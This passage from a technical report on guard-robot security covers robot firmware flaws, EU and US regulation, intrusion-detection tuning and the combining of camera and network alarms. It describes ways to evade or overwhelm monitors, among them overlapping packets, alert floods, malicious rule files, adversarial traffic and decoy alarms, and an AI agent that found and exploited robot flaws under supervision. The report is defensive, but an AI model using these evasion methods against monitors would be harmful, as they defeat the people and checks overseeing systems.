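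Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out that an attacker could still use a key obtained earlier, or an account linked to the robot. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

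| Flaws | Published | Scores | Fix, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision 60, software 0.27.2 | October 2025 | 9.2, 8.7, 7.0 | None reported |
| Vision 60, app 5.5.0 | July 2026 | 8.7, 8.7, 7.7 | None reported |
| UniPwn (Go2, B2, G1, H1) | September 2025 | 7.3 (older scale) | Announced in September 2025, but a similar flaw turned up in one robot dog in 2026 |
| Go2, messages without authentication | February 2026 | 8.5 | Unlikely for the EDU version |
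| UniBLEed (G1 EDU) | August 2026 | 8.7, 7.7 | Cloud service fixed; new firmware reportedly blocks the rest |

INCIBE lists no known attacks that use the Vision 60 flaws.

### Mistakes that keep recurring

If all robots share a key, an attacker who buys or finds one robot can extract the key and use it against the rest. Unitree seems to have given each G1 its own key by the time of UniBLEed, which would have been an improvement if the cloud service had not disclosed the keys.

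Makers also tend to treat a nearby or plugged-in device as if it belonged to the owner. That may be tolerable in a living room, but a guard robot works near strangers. One window-cleaning robot has a Bluetooth module with a range of about 70 metres, according to its datasheet. If a patrol robot had a similar module, someone in a parked car outside the fence could reach it over Bluetooth.

ROS 2 and DDS messages lack authentication partly for convenience, since a new module can join and start working without any set-up. This suits a laboratory where everyone on the network is a colleague, but on a guard robot it lets an unknown device on the network read the sensors and perhaps issue commands.

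Cloud services often check that someone has logged in but not that the robot belongs to them. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that in February 2026 the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building his own remote control for a DJI robot vacuum when he found that he had access to 6,700 vacuums. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a similar case with Shark vacuums, in which anyone with a digital certificate taken from one machine could command others in the same cloud region until the maker fixed the service in July. An operator cannot repair such a flaw, but can test for it by trying to reach the robot from a second account.

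These mistakes go back to at least 2017, when IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, including network services that required no login, unencrypted communication and unsigned updates.

### What root access means for a guard

With root access, an attacker controls what the robot reports as well as what it does. In ARGUS, an attacker with root access on the Raspberry Pi could replace the live video with yesterday's or make the face check accept a stranger. On the ZimaBoard, the attacker could switch off the IDS rules for one address and leave the others running, so the log would look normal. The containers that separate the ARGUS programs do not protect against someone who controls the computer they run on. An attacker who controlled the message broker could interfere with both kinds of alarm.

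An attacker with root access to the Raspberry Pi can also defeat some of the defences proposed for the cameras. If the Pi signs the images, the attacker can have it sign false ones. Keeping the signing key in a secure chip prevents the attacker from copying it, but the chip will still sign whatever the Pi sends. In the same way, the attacker can falsify the regular status messages that tell the control room where the robot is.

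The robot may also store passwords for other systems, such as the building's Wi-Fi or the video system. It should have its own account on each, so that staff can cancel its access without changing everyone else's.

According to Laflamme, an attacker who hacks a G1 could spy through its camera and microphone, replace its recognition models and disable collision detection. The robot weighs about 40 kilograms, so a collision could injure someone. An attacker who controls the speaker could also give instructions to staff or visitors, who might well obey a security robot.

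An attacker with root access can fake the robot's reports, so staff need to check from outside that it is working properly. At random times, the control room could ask the robot to turn around and flash its lamp, and watch it through a fixed camera. If an attacker were replaying old video from the robot, the video would not show the turn. Staff can also run a harmless test scan on the network and walk past the robot without a badge, then check that both alerts arrive.

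### AI agents that find flaws

IOActive bases its argument that AI tools have replaced specialist knowledge mainly on a March 2026 study by Alias Robotics and outside researchers, including Laflamme and Peng. The study has the same main title as Alias Robotics' G1 study, *Cybersecurity AI*. In it, an AI agent called CAI looked for weaknesses in a robotic lawnmower, a powered walking exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The team gave CAI the product names but no documentation. CAI searched for network and radio connections, tested them and, where possible, built working attacks. People guided the work and intervened when a test reached the makers' servers.

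The team reports 38 flaws, of which 9 were in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The lawnmower had an open debugging service that gave root access without a password. All lawnmowers of this make also shared one login to the maker's message server, which still had its default administrator password. CAI counted 267 robots connected to that server and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The exoskeleton accepted commands, including motor commands, from any Bluetooth device in range.

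A stricter count would include about 32 of the 38 entries. It would leave out two that concern data protection law, two that come from reading code without a working attack, one that is an assumption about a chip's default settings, and one that appeared only once. The team also assigned the severity scores itself.

The tests took about seven hours in total, against an estimated 33 for human experts. Only one of the three comparisons uses a real human test, in which an outside team spent about five hours on the exoskeleton and got similar results. The abstract refers to months of specialised research, which conflicts with the 33-hour estimate. The researchers also note that the times were approximate and not controlled measurements.

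The study has other limits. Alias Robotics makes CAI and sells protection software for robots, so it has an interest in the result. The sample was only three robots, none of them a guard robot. The team does not report how often CAI raised false leads. Because experts supervised CAI, the study does not show how far a beginner would get with it. Azdoufal's case is better evidence on that point, because he was working with AI tools and wasn't looking for a flaw.

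The team chose not to request CVE numbers, arguing that the CVE system does little to get flaws fixed, so a buyer who searches the public register for these robots will probably find none of the 38 flaws. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers.

Defenders can use the same tools, which have improved since the study. Anthropic reported on 2 December 2026 that its Claude models, given program code without hints, found 11 of 21 known past logic errors, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A robot maker could run such a check before every release, but because the models missed 10 of the errors, a clean result would not prove that the code was sound.

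### Remedies, starting with the most effective

The table gives a judgement of how far four remedies would have helped against the flaws described above.

| Flaw | Separate network | Bluetooth off | Unique, secret keys | Authenticated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision 60, forged tablet commands | Partly; 4G remains | No | No | Yes |
| Vision 60, credentials in the app | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
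| Vision 60, administration page | Partly | No | No | No; it needs a login |
| UniPwn | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Go2, message flaw | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| UniBLEed over the network | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| UniBLEed over Bluetooth | No | Yes | Only if the cloud keeps them secret | No |

Putting the robots on a separate network segment comes first because it reduces many risks at once and doesn't depend on the maker. Besides the firewall that Cobalt AI recommends, the access point should block traffic between robots so that a hacked one cannot attack the others over Wi-Fi. The firewall does not stop someone who joins the robot's own internal network, and a 4G modem bypasses it. If the robot does not need the mobile link, staff should remove the SIM card.

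Turning off Bluetooth, the radio used for set-up, would have stopped UniPwn and the Bluetooth route of UniBLEed. If staff switch Bluetooth on twice a year for ten minutes, the robot is exposed for 20 minutes a year instead of all year. Staff can scan with a phone after each update to check that Bluetooth is still off. Some robots may have no Bluetooth switch. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, recommends isolated Wi-Fi and no Bluetooth for Unitree robots, but told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". A buyer who does not want to hack the robot should choose one with a Bluetooth switch.

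Unique keys limit the damage when an attacker opens one robot. Each robot should generate its own key and keep it in a secure chip, and the maker should not hold a copy. The operator also needs a way to replace the key after a tablet is stolen or an employee leaves. Otherwise, an old key could remain useful to an attacker for years, even after the maker fixed the original leak.

Secure boot and signed updates stop an attacker from installing altered software that survives a restart. The exoskeleton protected its updates only with a short checksum, which catches transmission errors. An attacker who changes the software can calculate a new checksum, but cannot produce the maker's signature without the private key. The robot should also refuse older versions, because one with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Laflamme and Peng installed version 1.1.7 on their Go2 with a community recovery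 tool and began their research from that version.

Secure boot does not prevent an attack on a running program, and it may not cover stored data. The program in the Go2 attack was stored as if it were the customer's own, so a check of the maker's files would probably have missed it. Restarting the robot regularly and comparing its list of customer programs with a copy kept elsewhere would help with both problems.

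Authenticating DDS messages directly addresses the Go2 flaw. With SROS2, a set of tools for the ROS 2 security extension, an unknown computer on the network could no longer send the robot a program. The March 2026 study cites two papers on SROS2's weaknesses. One found design flaws, and the other showed that someone who steals the stored keys through the software supply chain can compromise a vehicle's control. An attacker with root access can probably read the stored keys too, so SROS2 offers much less protection against someone who has already broken into the robot than against a stranger on the network.

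An intrusion prevention system for ROS 2 would watch the messages between modules and act on suspicious ones, for example by blocking an order to switch off obstacle avoidance. The same study mentions one such system, RIPS, from 2024. Adding such a system is a lower priority because its rules for normal behaviour take time to write, and a wrong rule could stop the robot on patrol. The system should run on a separate computer, since an attacker with root access to the robot's main computer could otherwise switch it off.

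Before signing the contract, while it is still possible to choose another robot, a buyer should have the robot tested by someone who does not work for the maker. Along with the usual login checks, a tester can find out within a few days whether two robots share a key, whether a second cloud account can reach the robot, and whether it installs altered or outdated software. Testing two units costs more than testing one, but it is the best way to find shared keys. The buyer should see the full report, not just a certificate.

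The contract should also set deadlines for fixes. A serious flaw in the Go2's app took 113 days to fix, and after 130 days Ghost Robotics had announced no fix for the July flaws. A buyer could ask for a fix or a written workaround within 30 days, and for the right to return the robot if neither arrives. Piacente (2026) reports in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* that the G1 researchers also recommend checking public purchase contracts and requiring signed firmware.

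### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most network-connected products with software, including commercial robots. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty does not apply to a flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, so it would probably not have covered UniBLEed.

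From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and must provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. A shared key or an administration page without a login would be hard to defend under these rules. Robots put on the market before that date are exempt from the main duties unless someone modifies them substantially, so a site that buys a robot in 2026 needs a contract that guarantees security updates. The Act also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence, which may include military versions of patrol robots.

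The Act lists intrusion detection systems and biometric readers among the "important" products that face stricter checks before sale. A robot's core function determines whether it belongs in that group, so building in one of these products is not enough by itself. The core function of a robot sold to guard both a building and its network is open to argument, so its maker should settle the question early.

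The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It deals with physical danger. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and makers must protect safety software against tampering. An attacker should therefore not be able to switch off a robot's collision detection over Wi-Fi, but the Regulation does not protect the accuracy of the robot's alarms. It also covers machines that a company builds for its own use, so a firm that built its own version of ARGUS to patrol its site would probably fall under it but not under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products supplied commercially.

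US limits depend more on who made the equipment. SlashGear reports that the Federal Communications Commission has banned imports of new drone models from the Chinese company DJI, and of drone components, and that DJI sued in February 2026. The ban doesn't cover ground robots, so a guard service could lose access to new DJI drones but keep buying Chinese robot dogs. An older rule, section 889 of the defence authorisation act passed in 2018, bars federal agencies from buying equipment that relies on video surveillance or telecoms parts from five Chinese companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and Huawei. A ground robot with a Hikvision camera could fall under that rule even if an American company assembled it, so a supplier to the government needs a list of the robot's parts as well as the name of its maker.

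## Testing the network monitor

A robot with secure software can still miss an attack on the building's network. Its monitor may receive too little traffic, or staff may overlook a real alert among hundreds of false ones. A tester can measure both problems without breaking into anything.

### From packet to alert

*Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems* (Asad and Gashi, 2022) describes the similar stages in which Snort and Suricata process traffic. A capture library copies packets from the network port. A decoder reads each packet's headers, preprocessors put the contents into a standard form, and the detection engine compares the result with the rules. An operator can also place either program in the path of the traffic so that it can block packets. ARGUS apparently only inspects copies of packets, so if its monitor crashes, the network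 keeps running and the crash may go unnoticed.

The monitor also has to reassemble messages split across several packets, joining the pieces exactly as the receiving computer does. Otherwise, a rule that searches for "ATTACK" would find nothing if one packet contained "ATT" and the next "ACK". When a rule matches, its class sets the alert's default priority, with 1 as the most urgent.

### What a moving robot receives

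A network switch sends each packet only to the destination computer's socket, so the monitor needs a mirror port, a socket to which the switch copies the building's traffic. Without one, the monitor receives only its own packets and broadcasts, which go to every device on the same segment. Wi-Fi has much the same limits because its encryption normally gives each device its own key.

Sending the mirrored traffic to a patrolling robot takes a lot of radio capacity. If the traffic averages 300 megabits per second, it adds up to about 3.2 terabytes a day, and every dead spot on the route interrupts the transfer. It makes more sense to keep the IDS beside the switch and send the robot only the alerts, since a thousand one-kilobyte alerts total one megabyte. A radio monitor would be more useful on the robot, because a patrol could find an unauthorised Wi-Fi access point in a corner that no fixed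 receiver covers.

Encryption limits what even a well-placed monitor can detect. The toy rule from *GRIDAI* that searches for ".abc" in a web address would find nothing in an encrypted connection. The monitor can still read addresses, ports, packet sizes and timing, so it can detect port scans and floods. It would probably miss an intruder who logs in over an encrypted connection with a stolen password.

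### The false alarm in the ARGUS paper

A monitor could raise the alert printed in *ARGUS* without a mirror port, because the packet that triggered it is an ordinary DHCP request for an address. Rodriguez Hernandez (2016) explains in *MY SNORT DETECT only one IP* that the device gives 0.0.0.0 as its source because it has no address yet, and broadcasts the request to the whole segment because it doesn't know where the DHCP server is. The alert therefore doesn't show that the robot could read traffic between two other computers.

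The alert's label matches Snort's rule 527, which detects packets with identical source and destination addresses. The rule's references date from 1997 to 1999, when such packets could crash some computers. Timofte and colleagues describe the two addresses in their example as identical, but they are 0.0.0.0 and 255.255.255.255, so the rule should not have fired.

Edwards (2012), in *Snort alarm sameip*, asked the Snort mailing list about the same alert and later inferred that the rule had matched address fields inside the DHCP message, which were all identical. A likelier cause is that Snort's address comparison treats 0.0.0.0 as a match for any address.

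Tuning the rule takes one line of configuration. In *ignore dhcp traffic from modem/router*, Hoel (2014) answered a user whose ordinary laptops and tablets set off the alert. He suggested either suppressing rule 527 for packets from 0.0.0.0 or disabling the rule. Suppression is better because the rule still works for packets that really do have two identical addresses. If 300 phones and laptops each join the network three times a day, suppression removes at least 900 alerts daily. The alert's appearance in the paper suggests that the team had not tuned its rules.

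Real attacks on DHCP look different. Elastic's *Potential DHCP Starvation via High Client MAC Cardinality* describes a rule that detects a burst of requests from many different device addresses, a sign that someone is trying to use up the supply of network addresses. The operator should keep a rule like this after suppressing rule 527, though a crowd reconnecting to the Wi-Fi can also trigger it.

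### Ten attacks among a million events

Even a well-tuned monitor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000,000 events a day and 10 of them are hostile. If it detects 99 percent of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones a day.

True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

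Share of alerts that are real: 9.9/1,009.9 ≈ 1%

At five minutes each, checking all the alerts would take 84 hours of work a day. Perfect detection would add only 0.1 true alerts a day, so reducing false alarms would help much more. If stricter rules cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent but detected only 90 percent of attacks, staff would find 9 attacks among about 109 alerts a day, which would take about nine hours to check. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

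*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of Suricata rules in security operations centres, summarises earlier research showing that a minority of rules cause most of the alerts. About a quarter of alerts come from failed attacks, and almost half from benign triggers, where the rule matches correctly but the behaviour is acceptable. In 2003 a user who signed as Matt complained that rule 527 was filling his database. His alerts apparently came from a computer querying its own name server, which is a benign trigger. If five rules caused 800 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example, about one alert in 21 would be real after those rules were fixed.

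### Evasion, floods and faulty software

An attacker can exploit the way a monitor joins packets. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, tested what happens when two pieces of a message overlap but contain different data. Some operating systems keep the older data, some keep the newer, and some discard both. If the monitor makes a different choice from the target computer, it may read harmless text while the target receives the attack. It may also raise an alarm about an attack that never reached the target.

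A flood of alerts can hide a real one. Suppose the alert handler processes 50 alerts per second and an attacker triggers 500 per second for ten minutes. The backlog reaches 270,000 alerts, and a real alert at the end of the queue waits 90 minutes, compared with the 0.84 seconds measured for ARGUS. Grouping alerts by rule and source would reduce most of a simple flood to a single line, and a separate queue for high-priority alerts would help unless the attacker also triggered those. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22264* (2026) also records a flaw in the Suricata engine in which too many alerts for one packet can corrupt memory.

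An attacker can use the rule file to silence an alert or to get into the monitor. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45761* describes a memory error in Suricata that a crafted rule could trigger while the rules load, and recommends loading only trusted rule sets. Every night, staff can also compare the active rules with a copy on another machine. Timofte and colleagues write that priority levels let ARGUS "dynamically learn and adjust rules as needed". An attacker might repeat a harmless trigger until the system learned to ignore it, so a person should approve every rule change.

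Several recent advisories concern flaws in how the two engines read hostile packets. On 4 March, Cisco (2026) disclosed five flaws in Snort 3 that let a remote attacker without a login restart the engine and interrupt inspection. An operator needs version 3.9.7.0 or later to fix all five, but the ARGUS prototype runs 3.1.72.0. Cisco rated the flaws medium severity and knew of no attacks that used them.

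Suricata's record is worse. In May 2026 the project fixed 16 flaws, 11 of which affected branch 7, the one ARGUS uses. It rated four of them critical, a rating it reserves for flaws that could let an attacker run code on the monitor just by sending traffic. It attributed the unusually high number of reports to AI-assisted analysis. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WCSVRYAX* describes one memory flaw in Suricata that Claude Mythos Preview found. Suricata's next release fixed 14 more flaws and was the last for branch 7, so a robot like ARGUS now has to move to branch 8.

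CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, lists a Suricata flaw that let specially formed connection requests bypass detection. Suricata fixed it in version 7.0.12, and ARGUS runs 7.0.2.

### Evading learned detectors

Some monitors replace rules with a model trained on examples of normal and hostile traffic. The model usually receives measurements of each connection, such as its duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes. Many studies attack the model by changing these measurements directly, which can produce combinations that no real traffic could have. For example, a connection of 100 packets and 50,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes, but an attack might change the average to 80 and leave the other two numbers unchanged.

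*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes such an attack, which moves the measurements of hostile connections towards the average of harmless ones. The study restricts these changes, for example to whole numbers of packets, but notes that even this doesn't guarantee an attacker could produce the traffic. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, likewise treats a successful attack on the measurements as a weakness in the model, not as proof that real traffic could evade it.

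Attacks that change real packets are better evidence. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial networks, cites a method by Tan and colleagues that predicts the measurements of a live connection and alters outgoing packets accordingly. It evaded most of the tested detectors at least 64.2 percent of the time. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports an attack on networks of small connected devices that slightly changes hostile traffic while keeping the attack working. It evaded the detector with high probability, without access to its internals. An additional filter caught most of the altered traffic without changes to the original detector.

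The two engines in ARGUS use rules, so these results matter only if an operator adds a learned detector. The vendor of that detector should be able to say whether its evasion tests used real packets.

### Running Snort and Suricata together

*ARGUS* presents its two engines as a way to cross-check alerts. Cross-checking helps less if the engines make the same mistakes. The table applies the figures from the million-event example to two engines.

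| Arrangement | True alerts per day | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| One engine | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 9.8 | 1 |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 10 | 2,000 |
| Two engines with identical errors | 9.9 | 1,000 |

Similar rules bring ARGUS close to the last row. Suricata can load Snort rules (*Performance Evaluation in High-Speed Networks by the Example of Intrusion Detection*, 2018), so a team that gives both engines the same rules gets mostly the same false alarms twice. But when Asad and Gashi replayed 14 days of a university's traffic from 2017 through both engines with different rule sets, the alerts barely overlapped. Requiring both engines to agree would then discard most alerts, including real ones.

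In an older comparison, *ASNM Datasets* (2019), Snort detected all 162 attacks and Suricata detected 118. Adding Suricata to Snort would have detected no more attacks, and requiring both to agree would have missed 44. The detection rules may have been very sensitive, which would also have produced more false alarms.

A second engine helps most against a bug that only one of the two engines has. Aubard and colleagues tested versions close to those in ARGUS. On one common protocol, overlapping data could hide an attack on FreeBSD and OpenBSD computers from Suricata, but not from Snort. On another, it could hide an attack on Solaris computers from both engines. Both take their reassembly methods from the same research, published in 2005 and 2007. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) extends the test to three overlapping pieces of data. Both engines joined some sequences differently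 from Debian and OpenBSD, but only Suricata differed from Windows.

Some failures would affect both engines in ARGUS because they share one ZimaBoard. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22258* (2026) describes traffic that makes Suricata use more and more memory until the operating system stops it, and Snort might run short of memory too. Running the second engine on a separate computer would keep one engine's memory use from affecting the other, but both would still depend on the same copy of the traffic.

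### A test with recorded traffic

Recordings let a tester repeat every trial with the same packets. Four tests cover the main failures.

| Test | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic | Replay a week of ordinary traffic | Alerts per day, by rule |
| Attacks | Mix known attacks into the same recording | Share detected by each engine |
| Overload | Speed up the replay until packets go missing | Dropped packets and alert delay |
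| Lost link | Disconnect the mirrored copy, then stop each engine | Time until the control room gets an alarm |

The attack recording has to include harmless traffic. If it contains only attacks, every alert is correct and the test can't measure false alarms, as *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* points out. As in the camera trials, the monitor has to detect all of 59 different attacks of one type before the tester can conclude that its miss rate for that type is below 5 percent.

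Asad and Gashi also replayed traffic with rules from earlier and later dates. An operator can likewise replay last month's recording after each rule update. If a new rule fires on the old traffic, it may reveal an attack that the monitor missed.

An overloaded monitor can miss attacks even when it drops few packets. If it drops 5 percent of packets at random and needs ten particular packets to recognise an attack, it receives all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Suricata reports how many packets it has dropped, so the loss is easy to check. Timofte and colleagues say the alert delay stayed below one second under high network load, but they give no load figure. The tester should start with traffic from the busiest hour on the real network and then double its speed, with both engines running, because two engines on one small computer compete for the same processor.

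A lost link is easy to overlook because a monitor that receives nothing raises no alerts. To test for this, a fixed computer can send a harmless marked packet to another fixed computer once a minute, and each engine can have a rule that raises an alert for it. If the control room receives no matching alert for three minutes, the mirror port, the engine, the message broker or the radio link has failed. Staff should run this check while the robot is on patrol as well as at its dock, because the Wi-Fi has dead spots.

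## Combining camera and network alarms

Most camera alarms and most network alerts are false, as the earlier examples showed. A hybrid robot links the two because an alarm is more likely to be real when a separate source detects the same intruder. The ARGUS team has not published a measurement of this benefit, so the argument for linking relies on arithmetic and studies of other systems.

### Matching alerts by time, place and person

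*ARGUS* timestamps each camera alert and sends it through the message broker to a central monitoring layer, which also receives the network alerts. If a network alert and a physical anomaly fall "within the same cadence", the system treats them as one incident. Timofte and colleagues don't say how long that period is, although its length largely determines whether a link is meaningful.

If false network alerts arrive at random times and average k per time window, the chance that at least one falls within the window for a given false camera alarm is 1 − e⁻ᵏ.

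| False network alerts per day | Linked by chance, window of 5 minutes either side | Linked by chance, window of 1 minute either side |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 100 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 7% | 1.4% |

If the network monitor raised 1,000 false alerts a day, as in the earlier example, almost every camera alarm would appear to be confirmed. The operator therefore has to tune the monitor before linking it to any other system.

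A short window also needs accurate clocks. In *Performance evaluation of cyber-physical intrusion detection on a robotic vehicle* (2015), Vuong, Loukas and Gan combined network and movement data on a small robot and had to correct for differences between their measuring devices' clocks. If the Raspberry Pi in ARGUS ran three minutes behind the ZimaBoard, a one-minute window would miss every real pair. An attacker could cause the same failure by shifting one clock, without changing any alerts.

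Attackers can also get around a short alarm window by stealing a password on Monday and walking in on Thursday. The system therefore also needs a review over a longer period, such as a weekly list of network alerts and physical incidents that concern the same room or account.

Matching alarms by place reduces chance links further. If the 100 false alerts were spread evenly over 20 zones, the chance of a false link within five minutes would fall from 50 percent to about 3 percent. But a network alert contains a network address, not a physical location. *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) describes a way to estimate the location by recording which user owns each device, which Wi-Fi access point the device connected to, when, and for how long. The location is approximate because an access point covers several rooms.

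In *Toward the Integration of Cyber and Physical Security Monitoring Systems*, Fausto, Gaggero and colleagues (2021) also match events by person. It is suspicious if an employee's computer opens protected files before the employee has arrived, or if an employee is in the control room and logged in remotely at the same time. The team found that logs from a real power plant identified the same person in different ways. The gate log used names or car registrations, the control room log used names or employee numbers, and the remote login log sometimes gave only a company. A site needs a single list of identities before it can apply such rules.

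### Misses and false alarms under each rule

Suppose the camera misses 10 percent of intruders and the network monitor independently misses 20 percent. If the system raises an alarm when either detects an intruder, it misses only the 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent who get past both. If it raises an alarm only when both detect the intruder, it catches 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 percent and misses 28 percent.

The effect on false alarms is the opposite. In an example day of 144 ten-minute periods, the camera raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without an intruder, and the network monitor does so in 10 percent.

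| Rule | Intruders missed | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 7 |
| Network monitor alone | 20% | 14 |
| Either is enough | 2% | 21 |
| Both must agree | 28% | 0.7 |

The 2 percent miss rate assumes that the camera's errors and the network monitor's errors are independent. If everyone who got past the camera also got past the network monitor, the "either" rule would miss 10 percent, the same as the camera alone.

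SAWSOC, an EU research project, takes the stricter approach. Its software compares the type of attack, the target and the time, and raises an alert only when these together indicate a potential attack. According to the project's summary, this produces few false positives, but such a rule can also discard real alarms.

Agreement between camera and network alarms is more useful for deciding which alarm to check first. If an intruder came about once a week, or in 1 of every 1,000 periods, about 1 in 56 camera alarms would be real, rising to about 1 in 8 when the network also raised an alarm. The control room can receive every alarm and list those raised by both sources first.

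These figures overstate the network monitor's performance because many intruders never touch the network. The woman with the bolt cutters in California wanted copper cable, and nothing she did would have produced a suspicious packet. If only 30 percent of intruders do anything on the network, the monitor misses 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76 percent of them. The "either" rule then misses 7.6 percent, the "both" rule misses 78 percent, and a linked alarm is real only about 1 time in 24. Cameras have the opposite gap because remote attackers never appear in front of them.

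The shared message broker adds a risk that neither detector can reduce. If there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker controls it and deletes both alarms, the miss rate under the "either" rule becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%

With the more realistic network figure, the combined chance of missing an intruder is about 12 percent. A better camera that missed only 5 percent of intruders would lower the chance from 6.9 percent to about 6 percent. Reducing the chance of a broker takeover to 1 percent would lower it from 6.9 percent to 3 percent. A second route for alerts, such as a separate cable from the network monitor straight to the control room, would help in the same way.

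### Studies that measured the benefit

Apparently nobody has measured how linking a patrol robot's camera alarms with network alerts affects intruder detection. The closest studies combine network data with other physical measurements.

*Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* (Müller, Ziras and Heussen, 2022) reports the clearest gain from combining network data with physical readings. The researchers tested four types of learned detector on a model water system with eight tanks, under attacks that included traffic floods, scans and interception of messages between the controllers. They scored each detector by F1, which combines missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Adding readings from pumps, valves and pressure sensors to the network data raised the average score by 0.155. The best detector went from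 0.61 to 0.88, while another improved only from 0.59 to 0.63.

Müller and colleagues tested on attacks that were entirely absent from the training data, whereas several earlier studies had tested on pieces of the attacks they trained on. The best detector wrongly flagged 86 of 1,546 normal seconds, or about 200 an hour. Reporting the most frequent result of the last six seconds removed most isolated errors but raised the average detection delay from 0.75 to 3 seconds, which a guard would hardly notice.

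A water system repeats the same cycle all day, so an odd reading stands out. People in a building behave much less regularly, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

Vuong and colleagues tested a detector on a small wheeled robot, with mixed results. The detector first used only network traffic and computer load, then added wheel speed, vibration and power use. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

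| Attack on the robot | Network and computer data only | With physical data |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of network traffic | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| False movement commands | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Malware that slows the network | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Malware that uses up the processor | 0.91 | 0.97 |

For the flood, the share of attack moments the detector missed rose from 7 to 41 percent. The flood made the robot stop at irregular intervals, and the detector probably learned a pattern of movement that did not recur in the final test. Adding a source of data can therefore make detection worse, so an operator should test each pairing separately. The robot was on a stand with external power, which removed most of the variation a patrol would add.

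In the power plant study, Fausto and colleagues trained detectors on three months of real entry and login records and tested them on invented suspicious events, because no records of complex combined attacks existed. The best detector caught every suspicious event. But these made up only 2.3 percent of the test set, and the detector also flagged normal events that made up 1.9 percent, so about 45 percent of its alarms were false. If only 1 event in 1,000 were suspicious, about 95 percent of its alarms would be false. The other two detectors missed 43 and 57 percent of the suspicious events. Some of these events, such as a remote login by someone already in the building, can be detected only by combining the logs. For the others, Fausto and colleagues didn't measure how much combining the logs improves on monitoring them separately.

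The NTNU thesis *Using machine learning to detect cyber and physical attacks in mobile robots* comes closest to studying a guard robot. It tests detection of two physical and two cyber attacks on a Boston Dynamics Spot and reports promising results. Like Vuong's experiment, it concerns attacks on the robot rather than intruders in the building.

### Decoys and repeated alarms

Linking camera and network alarms also gives attackers new ways to manipulate the robots. ARGUS can forward a scream or gunshot alert to other units, so a recording played in the east car park might draw several robots there. A robot that drives 200 metres at 1.5 metres per second, looks around for two minutes and returns is away for more than six minutes. If linked alarms get top priority, the attacker can make the decoy more convincing by running an easily detected network scan from a nearby laptop. The control room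 should send one robot and keep the others on their routes.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) studies decoy attacks that distract staff. In its example, an attacker triggers a stream of failed database logins while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor, and the operators are so busy with the logins that they miss the temperature alarm. The paper proposes software that temporarily makes some alerts less noticeable so that an operator can finish dealing with the current one. In simulations with modelled operators, this reduced the risk by up to 20 percent. An attacker who knew which alerts the software played down could also try to hide among them.

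Attackers can flood the camera with false alarms too. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews attacks that make a detector report people or objects that are not there. Other attacks corrupt tracking, which follows a person from image to image, so that the system attaches one person's history to another. In a hybrid system, a wrong track could link a network alert to an innocent visitor and send the guards after them.

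Guards already have many alarms to deal with. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Physical security is becoming a data operations problem* reports a 2026 survey by the security software company HiveWatch, in which organisations averaged 342 physical alarms a day, or about one every four minutes. They classed 32.5 percent as false, an average of about 111 a day. Organisations with more than 1,000 employees classed 44 percent as false. HiveWatch has a commercial interest in the problem, and respondents may have defined "false" differently.

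An intruder can set off the same door alarm every night for two weeks, which will tempt staff to mute the sensor, and then enter on the fifteenth night. Any muting should expire within a day, and a guard or another camera should cover the door until then. After a third unexplained alarm at the same place, staff should inspect the site instead of lowering the alarm's priority.

### One module that vouches for another

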